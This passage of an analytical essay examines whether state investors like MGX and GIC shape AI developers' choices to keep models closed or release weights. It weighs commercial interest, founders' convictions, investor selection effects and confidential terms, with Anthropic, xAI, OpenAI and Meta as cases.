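Fear of misuse is harder to separate from commercial interest, because both favour closed models. Comparing Anthropic and xAI helps. Both are American companies that sell access to their models and have taken money from MGX and Qatar, but xAI has published older models and Anthropic hasn't. Anthropic also gives up sales for security reasons. It charges the same price for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Mythos. But it sells Mythos only to organisations that pass its checks and to customers of one of its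 security products, while a company that cared only about revenue would sell to anyone who could pay. Amodei's policy proposals are weaker evidence of concern about misuse, because, as AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out, the chip controls and action against distillation he wants would also protect Anthropic's investment in its models.

Security fears can also lead companies to control open releases without pressure from a state shareholder. Zuckerberg said in August that Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

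Founders' convictions have been a surprisingly poor guide to how openly their companies release models. Musk criticised OpenAI for abandoning openness shortly before he published Grok-1 (Brady, 2024, *Musk's xAI open-sources Grok-1 Model*). By August 2025 MGX had invested in both OpenAI and xAI, so comparing them is the best test of whether convictions explain openness. Despite their leaders' public quarrel over openness, the two companies had much the same policy. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August and xAI published Grok 2 on 23 August, but both kept their best models closed. Zuckerberg has campaigned for openness, but he also keeps his strongest model closed. Convictions probably matter more when a founder, like Liang at DeepSeek, has firm control and can afford to forgo some revenue.

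### When states choose companies that already suit them

An investor can end up with shares in mostly closed developers without having influenced any of them. Suppose a state fund with no influence over release decisions had bought shares in the makers of the top four models in Mozilla's September ranking. All four models were closed, so a later study would find that the fund's companies kept their best models private. If the fund had instead bought shares in the makers of the next four, the same study would find that its companies published their best models.

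MGX's stakes in American developers look like this kind of selection. Semafor describes Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as frontrunners, and a fund that wants shares in the leading private American companies will mostly end up with developers of closed models. Singapore's GIC has backed both Anthropic and Reflection, an American start-up that develops open-weight models. Both investments make sense for a fund that expects the companies to grow, whether or not they release their weights.

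Selection can also hide a real effect. A government that wants AI under tight control may invest only in companies that already keep their models closed, then use its influence to stop them from releasing those models openly. The release record would show no change, as it does at Anthropic. To detect this influence, researchers would need to know what Anthropic would have done without Gulf or Singaporean money, and no nearly identical company with different shareholders exists for comparison.

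Confidential terms cause a similar problem. A clause requiring a developer to consult an investor before publishing a model's weights would have no visible effect if the developer never wanted to publish.

Dropped plans to release a model openly are hardest to detect when the company never announced them. It is noticeable that Grok 3 has not been released openly only because Musk gave an approximate date. If executives at another developer had considered publishing last year's model and dropped the idea because a shareholder disliked it, outsiders would have no missed deadline to ask about. Another count of published models could not reveal such a case, but internal emails or testimony from former employees could.
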